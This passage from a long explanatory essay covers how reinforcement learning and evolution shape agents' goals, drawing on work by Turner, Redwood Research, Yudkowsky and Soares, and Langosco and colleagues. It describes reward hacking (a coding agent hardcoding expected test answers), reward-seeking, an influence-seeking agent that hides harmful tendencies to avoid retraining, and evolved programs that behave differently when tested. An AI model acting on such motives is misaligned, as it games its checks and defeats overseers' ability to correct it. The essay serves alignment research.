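r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V, with 0 < β ≤ 1

They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the agent in the three-state world will get stuck on the ladder if the harvest is large enough and the wait long enough. This happens because the agent can be on the ladder at any step but at the harvest only rarely, so a small reward collected at every step outweighs a large one collected once every hundred steps.

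This mistake is easy to make. Developers often add rewards for intermediate steps so that agents learn faster. Reward functions learned from human choices can have the same fault, because people choose partly based on what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps in this way, and a standard learning method assumes they are judging only the immediate reward, then with unlimited data the method recovers V instead of r. In the orchard above, an agent trained with V as its reward would stay on the ladder whenever the harvest was worth more than about 1.01, barely more than the penalty for climbing.

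The theorem about small mistakes applies only to the three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in an unpleasant but promising state, but they leave the general proof to future work. The ladder agent does what its reward function rewards, so the fault lies in that function, which Hubinger would call a failure of outer alignment. Ngo's chief executive, by contrast, may have had a good reward function and still finished training wanting the means. Either kind of agent would be hard to spot in a training world where the ladder always led quickly to the fruit.

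### Does training on reward make agents want reward?

Besides the red things, dust, resources and ladders discussed so far, the wrong goal could also be reward itself. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* is the standard reply to the assumption that agents trained on reward will want reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In the orchard, such an agent would let the fruit rot and pull a lever that adds points to its score. It would also stop picking once it knew the scoring had stopped. This definition is based on behaviour, so the agent needn't have any explicit representation of reward.

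Training on reward doesn't automatically produce such an agent, because the update can reinforce only what the agent has done. If the agent has never pulled the lever, training has never reinforced pulling it, however many points the lever would have given.

Turner's point is compatible with the other arguments and, if anything, makes them more pressing, since even a perfect reward function wouldn't guarantee the intended goal. An agent could also still learn to want reward through ordinary training. If it tries to work out what the grader is looking for, acts on its guess and scores well, the update will strengthen that way of thinking along with everything else that preceded the reward. Researchers have since measured reward-seeking in language models, so whether it ever happens is now an empirical question.

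In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Other agents, including the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built, plan around predicted reward, so it is closer to literally true that they are "trying to get reward". Reward hacking is a weaker objection to Turner than people often suppose. A coding agent that writes the expected answers straight into its program has found a bad way to pass the tests, but that alone doesn't show whether it cares about the tests, the score or finishing the job.

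### Does it matter how many wrong goals there are?

A more pessimistic argument is based on the number of possible goals. Almost any long-term goal would give a sufficiently shrewd agent a reason to behave well in training, since doing so would help it survive and pursue that goal later. If training selects more or less at random among the countless goals that score well, it is very unlikely to instil the intended one.

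Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose each fruit has 20 yes-or-no features, which makes 1,048,576 possible fruits. If the agent trains on 1,000 of them, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 different rules give the right answer on all the training fruits. A network that picked one of these rules at random would, on average, do no better than a coin toss on new fruit, yet real networks often do well on examples they have never seen. Training evidently favours some rules enormously over others, so we can't predict what it will find just by counting the possibilities.

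This refutes any argument that treats all the goals that fit as equally likely, but not one that weights them by the learner's bias. For example, if training favours simple goals, and "maximise my power" is about as simple as "do what the user wants", it would matter that the first has many equally simple variants. However, using that argument requires knowing the weights, and nobody knows them.

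The success of neural networks also doesn't show that the bias favours intended goals. Networks generalise well mostly to new examples of the sort they trained on. An agent that wants red things will also choose perfectly among a million new fruits from the orchard where ripe fruit is always red. Wanting red things and wanting ripe fruit lead to different choices about the green pear, and the training data contain no information about that case. This problem arises with only two candidate goals, so it doesn't depend on counting them.

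### Which motives spread during training

A better argument would estimate how strongly training favours each motive. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, have worked on a general approach called the behavioural selection model. The idea, as summarised in *Physics of RL*, is that a pattern of thought that correlates with high reward will become more common during RL. To predict whether a motive will spread, researchers ask what it would lead the agent to do and whether training would then strengthen that motive.

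Suppose a coding agent is rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a score from another AI model. An agent that wants reward gets as much of it as possible. So does an agent that wants something in the distant future and needs to survive training to get it, provided it makes no mistakes. An agent with many narrow drives, such as one for passing tests and another for getting a high score from the other model, could do equally well. An agent that only wants to write correct code gets slightly less reward if some of the tests are faulty, because correct code will fail those tests.

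According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motives that do equally well in training. Another is a desire to keep one's influence after training. These two motives lead to different behaviour if developers openly and honestly offer a high reward for a harmful act to see whether the agent will do it. A reward-seeker does it, but an influence-seeker declines because it expects the developers to train away whatever they find.

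Performance in training doesn't fully determine which goal an agent acquires, though. Training usually stops far short of the best possible score, and agents never try many of the tricks that would raise it, so inductive bias matters too. An agent can act quickly on narrow drives because it needn't think about graders or the distant future. But those drives don't help in an unfamiliar task, where an agent with a more general motive may already know what to do. The goal an agent acquires therefore depends heavily on how varied its training is.

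The rate at which a motive spreads can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose that on each attempt an agent reasons about its grader with probability p, and that it earns R₁ on average when it does and R₀ when it doesn't. If training adjusts the log-odds of p directly, the policy-gradient update changes them on average by

α · p · (1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

So a motive spreads faster the more it improves the score, but very slowly while it is rare. If two motives improve the score equally, one active in 10% of attempts spreads about 900 times as fast as one active in 0.01%.

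### Why variety might favour general motives

*Physics of RL* builds a similar but fuller model, in which the agent makes each attempt either by reasoning about reward or by just applying a local skill. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. Each improves with practice, and practice in one environment also helps somewhat in similar ones.

With one environment, reasoning about reward can beat the local skill either by starting with better scores, as long as the local skill doesn't catch up too fast, or by starting level and improving quickly enough to pull ahead. Adding environments has the same effect as speeding up the learning, because practice in each one also helps in the others. If reasoning about reward carries over between environments better than local skills do, enough variety will usually make it win even from a poor start. In the model, the rarer this reasoning is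 at the start, the more environments it needs to win. The line between winning and losing is roughly straight when initial rarity and the number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

The essay also reports simulations in which the environments differ, with starting skills and learning speeds drawn at random. Reward-seeking still increased with variety, but this result depends mostly on the assumption that reward-seeking improves scores on average and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. A reader objected that reasoning about reward may be of little use without local skill, in which case it would be more efficient to improve the skill and skip the reasoning. The reader added that arithmetic also carries over very well between tasks, yet it isn't reward-seeking.

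A much simpler calculation shows the effect of variety by itself. It leaves out most of what happens in real training and is only an illustration. Suppose there are M environments. In each, the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 of using a local habit that works only there, and a probability of 0.0001 of using a general strategy that works everywhere. Both earn the same reward. The total amount of training, T, is fixed and divided equally among the environments, and each unit of training adds a to the log-odds of whatever it reinforces. A local habit is reinforced only in its own environment and gains aT/M. The general strategy gains in all of them and collects aT. The log-odds of the general strategy against the habit are therefore

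ln(0.0001 / 0.1) + aT − aT/M = ln(0.001) + aT(1 − 1/M)

With aT = 8, the results are as follows.

| Environments (M) | Log-odds of the general strategy against the habit | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.9 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 10 | +0.3 | 1.3 to 1 |

The general strategy overtakes the habit at eight environments, even though it never earns more reward and there is no extra training. The calculation favours the general strategy by assuming that a strategy gains at the same speed however rarely the agent uses it. But in the policy-gradient formula above, a strategy that the agent tries once in 10,000 attempts gains very slowly.

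The general strategy in the table could equally be "work out what the grader rewards" or "work out what the task is for and do that". In a set of orchards where ripe fruit is red in one, yellow in another and purple in a third, the habit of picking red things becomes less likely relative to both. But if the two general strategies earn the same reward, they both gain aT, and whichever was likelier at the start stays likelier by the same factor. Variety alone therefore gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

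A flawed grader can lead training to favour reward-seeking over wanting to do the task properly. Suppose that wanting to do the task properly is ten times as likely as reward-seeking at the start but receives only 90% as much reward, and that gains are proportional to reward. With aT = 8, the intended goal gains 7.2 and reward-seeking gains 8, so the odds in favour of the intended goal fall from 10 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. With ten times as much training, the gains are 72 and 80, and the odds are about 300 to 1 in favour of reward-seeking. On these figures, a slightly faulty grader does little damage over a modest amount of training but makes reward-seeking the far more likely result when training is much longer.

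A reader of *Physics of RL* asked whether "reward-seeking" is supposed to mean bad behaviour. The reader's example was an agent meant to improve its user's health and rewarded according to the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might tamper with its own reward signal, force the user to exercise on pain of death, or suggest sensible routines. The essay's author replied that suggesting sensible routines would be consistent with reward-seeking, since an agent could consider what a good grader would reward and then do it. The reward-seeking model describes how an agent reasons, but doesn't specify how it will behave once the grader has gone.

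### Measuring the pressures

*Physics of RL* calls its assumptions strong and unrealistic, and proposes testing them on small language models in which researchers can set the starting odds and measure how skills carry over. On 3 December 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a more general method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which they had tested on several RL pipelines and models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal.

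The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This agrees with the table above, where T was fixed and only M changed. The prediction is awkward for developers because varying the training worlds is the obvious way to stop an agent from confusing ripe fruit with red fruit. If the prediction is right, the same variety could encourage the agent to think about the grader.

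What happens then depends heavily on which general motive is already common. The research group Geodesic, which focuses on this question in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, wants more attention paid to the state of a language model just before heavy RL begins, because motives that are already common get reinforced more often, an effect it calls "rich-get-richer". *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same case by looking at motives that are missing. A reward function can only evaluate what the agent tries, so a good motive that never comes up during training isn't reinforced, whatever reward it would have earned.

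Developers can also try to change which motive training reinforces. In inoculation prompting, they rewrite the training instructions to permit the behaviour that a faulty grader rewards. If the instructions tell a coding agent to pass the tests by any means, an agent that follows instructions will also exploit a bad test, so it no longer earns less reward than a reward-seeker. Redwood Research thinks this can bring agents with aligned motives close to the best possible score. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, is less sure that training will reinforce the motive developers intend. The agent may have exploited the test because it wanted the reward, whatever the instructions permitted. In that case, training still strengthens reward-seeking, but ties it to the kind of environment where it was rewarded.

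## What does evolution, natural and simulated, show about selecting for goals?

For billions of years, natural selection has favoured genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet few people say they want more copies of their genes. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether this should worry people who train AI agents. Simulated evolution helps with part of the dispute because the experimenters know exactly what they selected for.

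### What people want instead of fitness

The quantity in question is inclusive genetic fitness, which has two parts, as Kaj Sotala (2023) explains in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. Direct fitness comes from the genes an individual passes on through its own offspring, and indirect fitness comes from helping others who carry the same genes. Suppose a woman has two children, and her help allows her full sister to raise two more than the sister would have managed alone. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so each of the sister's extra children counts half as much as one of the woman's own, and the woman's inclusive fitness is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

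Hardly anyone tries to maximise this number. People pursue food, sex, status and love, and many use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, emphasise this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that AI trained with current methods would end up with strange goals and cause human extinction as a side effect.

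*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains how the gap could have arisen. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter before their brains could connect winter, food and mating, and an urge to bury nuts worked without that understanding. Similarly, genes could link the taste of sugar to an existing reward system more easily than they could build in a concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition until people learned to manufacture sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares think language models that flatter their users have picked up a similar urge, because flattery often scored well in training.

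Many people want children, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids* that this is different from caring about genetic fitness. They point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas a man who cared about fitness would pay the bank. They also imagine a safe, cheap treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and prevents every illness. They expect most parents would want it, and such parents would love their children without caring about their genes.

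Soares (2022) distinguishes two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The modest one is that people trade fitness off against other things. The other, much bolder, is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The modest claim is hard to dispute, and it shows that strong selection for one thing can produce capable agents that want something else. It doesn't show how often that happens, or whether it happens when developers train a neural network.

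### Pope: people today are a new training run

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that evolution and AI training work differently. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve and its good behaviour doesn't keep up.) Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and built-in rewards, and each brain then learned for itself. Assuming the brain updates twice a second for 20 years, Pope estimates that one person goes through about 1.2 billion learning steps for every step of evolution. People's values come from that learning. AI developers mostly skip the evolution-like stage and directly adjust the network that will act.

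On this view, each person today is a new learner, trained in the city by an old reward system, rather than an agent that evolution trained on the savannah and then moved to the city. Suppose a designer gives agents points for red things, and trains one agent in an orchard and another from scratch in a toy shop. The second agent's fondness for red balls is weak evidence about what the first would do if moved to the shop.

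Pope's correction is a good one, and it means the human taste for ice cream is poor evidence about goal misgeneralisation, in which a single trained policy meets new situations. It is better evidence about what can happen when a reward function that worked in one world is used to train agents in another. Adults who had grown up without the contraceptive pill also started using it, but Pope would count them as still in training, since people keep learning all their lives.

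The correction matters less when developers do use two levels, for example by selecting among reward functions, or among designs for agents that then grow up in a simulated world, as Cannell wants to do. Pope goes further and concludes that forecasters should not cite evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects, probably rightly, that the same standard would rule out most other arguments from past cases. A past case is informative to the extent that its mechanism carries over, and some of evolution's mechanism carries over here.

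### Does a roomier learner help?

The squirrel's motive formed before the animal could represent the thing that mattered, which need not be true of a language model's motives. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, points out that human genomes contain no concept of inclusive fitness, while a current model can define it on request. Gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter in whichever direction improves the score, can therefore connect an agent's motives to concepts that were unavailable to evolution.

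The essay instead compares developers with dog breeders, who choose both the animals' surroundings and which of them reproduce. Most breeds now rarely attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. This is mildly encouraging, though the essay acknowledges that immensely intelligent dogs might replace humanity with owners who gave them more attention. Breeders have also had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and their animals could not outwit them.

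Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs from evolution but think the difference makes things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, had no room for a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way to build an animal that looked like a good friend was to build one that was a good friend. A large network, by contrast, has room for an enormous number of separate patterns, including rules for when to seem honest. They conclude that raising AI agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer tribe would not produce human values, and doubt that even rerunning evolution starting from jellyfish would.

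An agent with extra capacity could learn a subtle intended goal or many tricks for imitating it. Which it learns depends on the inductive bias of training and on whether the tricks ever fail, so extra capacity alone doesn't settle the outcome.

### Sotala: fitness measures selection

Sotala objects to the premise that evolution selected for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate and 16 dark, and breeds from all of the light ones, three quarters of the intermediate and half of the dark. If one gene controls colour, the light version rises from 60% to 67.5% of the copies of that gene. It has higher fitness only because the breeder favoured it, and whatever the breeder favoured would have had higher fitness too. The trait being selected for was paleness, and fitness is a measure of how strongly the breeder selected for it.

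Natural selection favours different traits as conditions change. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities and declined when the air cleared. Sotala thinks people have mostly kept the particular motives that selection favoured, such as caring for their children. Small families long predate modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, had fewer than farmers did, and people also limited their numbers by infanticide and neglect. On this view, developers who keep their selection criterion constant should expect agents to keep doing what they were selected for. Sotala calls this weak evidence for optimism.

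This refutes the idea that people have betrayed a single goal that they got from evolution. It helps developers less, because they can't see an agent's goal the way a breeder can see paleness. Selection in the training orchard favoured agents that picked fruit that was both red and ripe. Calling the selected trait "wanting ripe fruit" assumes which goal the agents acquired, and saying after the fact that evolution selected people for loving their children makes the same kind of assumption. The selection criterion also changes when agents train among other learning agents, because the others' changing behaviour changes what earns points.

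### Cannell: look at the score

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks the critics should look at evolution's result rather than its mechanism. Humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape, measured by how many copies of their genes exist. Cannell adds that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, there should be traces of it, such as signs of clever dinosaurs that suddenly went extinct or ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. Cannell concedes that nobody would be here to discuss it if human evolution had failed in that way, which makes our survival weaker evidence than it looks.

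Commenters replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number. A gene whose carriers always had slightly more offspring than their neighbours would spread until everyone had it, even if each copy slightly lowered the whole population's fertility and the species then died out. Cannell answered that humans are a success by any reasonable measure, and that selection also acts between groups and species.

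Cannell's argument shows that agents with proxy goals can produce excellent results for a very long time. But humans had most of that success while their proxies still led to children, so it resembles good performance in training. Birth rates have since fallen across the world. One commenter expected evolution to correct this, because groups that have few children shrink and others replace them. Developers can correct an agent in the same way only while they are still able to retrain or replace it.

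### What selection does with a scoring rule

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the scoring rule, and selection often finds ways to satisfy it that the experimenter never considered. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from dozens of researchers. In one, Karl Sims wanted virtual creatures that could move quickly, and some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. In another, a program that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board placed its pieces so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

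In a more worrying case, Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to block any mutation that made them copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed the fast ones, but copying sped up anyway. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's particular inputs, so they passed. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that used their speed-up only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing.

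None of these programs had a goal in any interesting sense or intended to deceive anyone, so the cases are evidence about scoring rules rather than motives. They show that a test which removes only the bad behaviour it detects will also select for behaving differently during the test.

### Evolving the reward itself

Evolution can also act on what an agent finds rewarding. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman gave each agent in a simulated world two inherited networks. One stayed fixed for life and rated how good the agent's current situation was. The other chose actions and learned from experience, treating a rise in the rating as reward. Ackley and Littman did not specify what the agents should value. Agents whose ratings taught them useful habits lived longer and left more offspring, and populations that both learned and evolved did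 better than those that did only one.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward function evolution ought to favour. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) and a longer paper the next year, they had an agent learn with each of many reward functions and kept the one that led to the highest fitness. In one experiment, fitness was the number of steps on which a simulated animal was not hungry. The animal could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different places. The best reward function also rewarded the animal for not being thirsty, although thirst was not part of the fitness measure.

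Suppose an orchard agent must drink before it can climb, the well is ten steps from the nearest tree, and the agent plans only three steps ahead. If it gets points only for fruit, it has no reason to visit the well. If it also gets a small reward for drinking, it will pick more fruit. A designer who compares the two agents by their harvests will therefore keep the one with the extra goal, which an agent with unlimited foresight wouldn't need.

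This is the clearest evidence that useful proxies don't arise only by accident. For a limited learner, the reward that produces the most fitness can differ from fitness itself. When it does, a search that works perfectly will select the proxy. The extra desire rewards a means to an end, as did the bonus that kept an earlier agent on its ladder forever. The search avoids rewards that cause such traps in the worlds where it tests them, but the same agent might drink all day in an untested world with a well beside every tree.

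### When selection favours helping

Some of the motives that evolution has favoured involve other individuals. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping spreads when

r · b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, meaning how much more likely they are to share the gene than two random members of the population. If a full sibling (r = 0.5) gains 3 and the helper loses 1, then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so helping spreads. For a half-sibling (r = 0.25), 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than 1, so helping dies out.

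The costs and benefits of altruism are hard to measure in real animals, so Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set them directly in a simulation in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the credit for an item, worth c, or give it up so that the other seven split a credit of b. Each robot's 33 genes set the connection weights of a small neural network, and one output determined whether the robot shared.

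Each population had 200 groups of robots and evolved for 500 generations, with fitter robots more likely to pass on their genes. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness (r) by filling groups with different numbers of clones. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b) and ran each combination 20 times. Sharing rose to nearly 100% when r was greater than c/b and fell to nearly zero when r was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of 50% on average but varied widely between populations, as expected if selection neither favored nor opposed sharing and its level changed by chance.

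Hamilton's rule held even though its original derivation assumed that genes have small effects, and single mutations in these robots often had large ones. Relatedness between partners also favored helping in other simulations. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help often, while robots with random partners evolved to actively avoid helping, so they helped less than they would have by chance.

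These results concern only behaviour. Waibel's robots could not recognise relatives or remember past encounters, and they could share with another robot without a model of what it wanted. The rule also gives agents no reason to be kind to people. If a designer has several copies of each orchard agent work together and selects by individual harvest, an agent that helps its copies helps spread the parameters they share. A human picker in the same orchard has none of those parameters, so r is zero, and helping the human must earn points in some other way to be selected.

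### Evolving concern for others

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined evolved rewards with social selection. Agents played two games in groups of five, earning a point for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick as fast as they can soon ruin the field.

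During training, each agent learned from its own points plus an extra reward:

total reward = own points + u(recent points of all five players)

The function u was a neural network with 14 adjustable numbers, and it evolved while the agents learned by RL. Recent points were counted in a running total that lost 2.5% of its value at every step, so a point lost half its weight in about 27 steps. Wang and colleagues varied who played with whom and how u evolved.

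| Extra reward | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total score of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators play together | No better |
| Each agent has its own, selected by its own score | Random | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own, selected by its own score | Cooperators play together | High scores in both games |
| All five share one, selected by the group's total score | Random | Similarly high scores |

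Making agents able to care about one another's points was therefore not enough. With random partners and individual selection, the extra reward evolved to favor selfish behavior. It helped the group only when cooperators met mainly other cooperators, or when selection acted on its effect on everyone who shared it. The shared version did about as well as a dislike of inequality that other researchers had designed by hand.

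The evolved motive also depended on the game. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' success rewarding. In Harvest, the network's two main weights were large and opposite in sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complicated preference that also discouraged others from taking too many apples. An agent that only enjoyed seeing others collect apples might have let them take them all.

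Because u had only 14 adjustable numbers and the agents had different partners in every episode, it had to be a simple motive that worked with many kinds of agent. This constraint resembles the narrow genome that Yudkowsky and Soares credit for real friendship, and it suggests that developers could build such a bottleneck on purpose. But the concern for others was in the reward function that trained the agents. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the trained policies would look after anyone in a different game or after the extra reward stopped.

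The agents also received exact counts of the points everyone else had earned. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing these with a noisier signal, such as a smile or a frown that other agents can see, and perhaps allowing deception. If an agent evolved to value its neighbours' smiles, it would have a new proxy to pursue, and the neighbours would have a reason to fake their smiles.

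## What goals do agents trained in game worlds turn out to have?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), unlike Wang and colleagues, tested their trained agents in altered worlds, using four simple video games. Their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first clear demonstrations of neural-network agents that kept their skills in a new setting but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

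### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues used games from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels, so the agents couldn't rely on memorised routes. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and trained on 100,000 levels. In each game, the researchers kept something constant during training and changed it afterwards. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points.

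| Game | During training | At test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, usually past the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top-right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow line | The maze holds a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
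| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The CoinRun agents may have been slightly drawn to the coin. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found no such effect, since their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Either way, training on 100,000 varied levels had not taught the agents to seek the coin, because the coin was at the end of every level.

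Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more reliably at test, and more randomisation helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. The cheese maze needed more randomisation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked in training.

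Unlike in the other cases, we can't tell which choice was wrong in the yellow-line maze without knowing what the designers wanted, because the reward function never distinguished yellow things from lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later traced the agent's preference for the yellow gem partly to how the network receives colour.

The keys-and-chests game is relevant to Ngo's worry that agents will come to want the means to a goal for their own sake. Agents earn reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so every key was worth having. In testing, half the keys were useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display at the top of the screen. The agents seem to have come to want keys for their own sake. However, they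 had never seen a spare key in training, so they may just not have learned when to stop collecting.

### Three different targets in one agent

The algorithm that trained these agents gives each network two outputs: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's prediction to determine whether a move went better or worse than expected. These predictions may not reveal what goal the actor is pursuing.

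In CoinRun, the agent did not acquire the goal its designers intended. They rewarded it for reaching a coin, but its critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor did not share the critic's target either. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, whereas an actor aiming for the wall would have stopped at it or come back. An engineer who inspected the critic to learn the agent's goal would have been wrong about both the coin and the agent's next move.

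An agent that keeps moving right might be pursuing a goal or just following a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the agent as a goal-seeker and averages over the goals it might have. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule that links what it sees to what it does. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more likely under the first explanation. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old location came from a goal-seeker, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

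The test gives sensible results, but Langosco and colleagues wrote those paths by hand. They did not apply the test to the CoinRun network, and they expect it to be intractable to compute in large environments. For CoinRun, the evidence of a goal is that the agents overcame new obstacles on the way to the same place.

### Following the wrong partner

Researchers built most of these games to produce a failure, but Shah and colleagues describe one that nobody planned. An agent moves through a 3D world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It receives a reward for visiting the right sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot that knows the order is sometimes present and may leave partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone. It was also trained separately to predict the partner's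 relative position, but the reward function included no reward for following.

During testing, the experimenters replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it from penalty to penalty and scored far below an agent that moves at random. It had the information to detect the mistake, because its observations include its past rewards. When the experimenters instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which would usually earn 0 or 1, much more than it scored by competently following the anti-expert.

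The agent could track where its partner went, but training had given it no reason to check whether the partner was right. This is a problem for Ngo's scheme, in which a worker learns to obey planners who know more than it does. If every planner in training is reliable, the worker may later obey unreliable ones too. The team that built the sphere agent suggests training it with a wider range of partners.

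In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, only the length of the episodes changed between training and testing. An agent in a grid world collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields when it could have been collecting apples. Its behaviour was somewhere between the intended goal and always preferring shields, so misgeneralisation can be a matter of degree. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had seen the monsters disappear during training, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

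An agent can change its own world enough to expose a bad goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent continuously in a forest, rewarding it for chopping trees. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cleared the forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to chop less. In a version where an empty forest could not regrow, it had no chance to learn this.

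### Cheese when it is close, otherwise the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained the maze network that sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Walls make those two distances differ, and an efficient planner would use only the number of steps. The network seems to be drawn to the cheese partly by how near it looks.

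Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting the difference from the network's activity made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They built a similar pattern for the top-right corner, using a maze whose reachable top-right point was higher up. Adding this pattern made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese pattern and adding the corner pattern at the same time produced both effects.

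These results fit better with two partly separate mechanisms, which nothing in training required the network to reconcile, than with a single scale that ranks both cheese and the corner. On a single scale, strengthening the pull of one should have had much the same effect as weakening the pull of the other. The network is better described as seeking the cheese when it is close and the corner otherwise than as pursuing either goal alone.

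### Predicting preferences from training history

These experiments explain an agent's goal after the agent has shown it, but developers would rather know in advance what goal a given course of training will produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this for agents that learn one goal and then another.

Brown and Young trained each agent in 8 × 8 mazes to reach a particular object, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave twelve possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which brought the total to 12 + 96 = 108 agents. To test the agents, they put two objects at a time in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first, over 100 episodes per pair. The tests added one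 colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach, making 24 objects and 276 pairs.

Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences between objects it had never had to choose between. To see whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object one score V per agent, using the Elo system from chess:

P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

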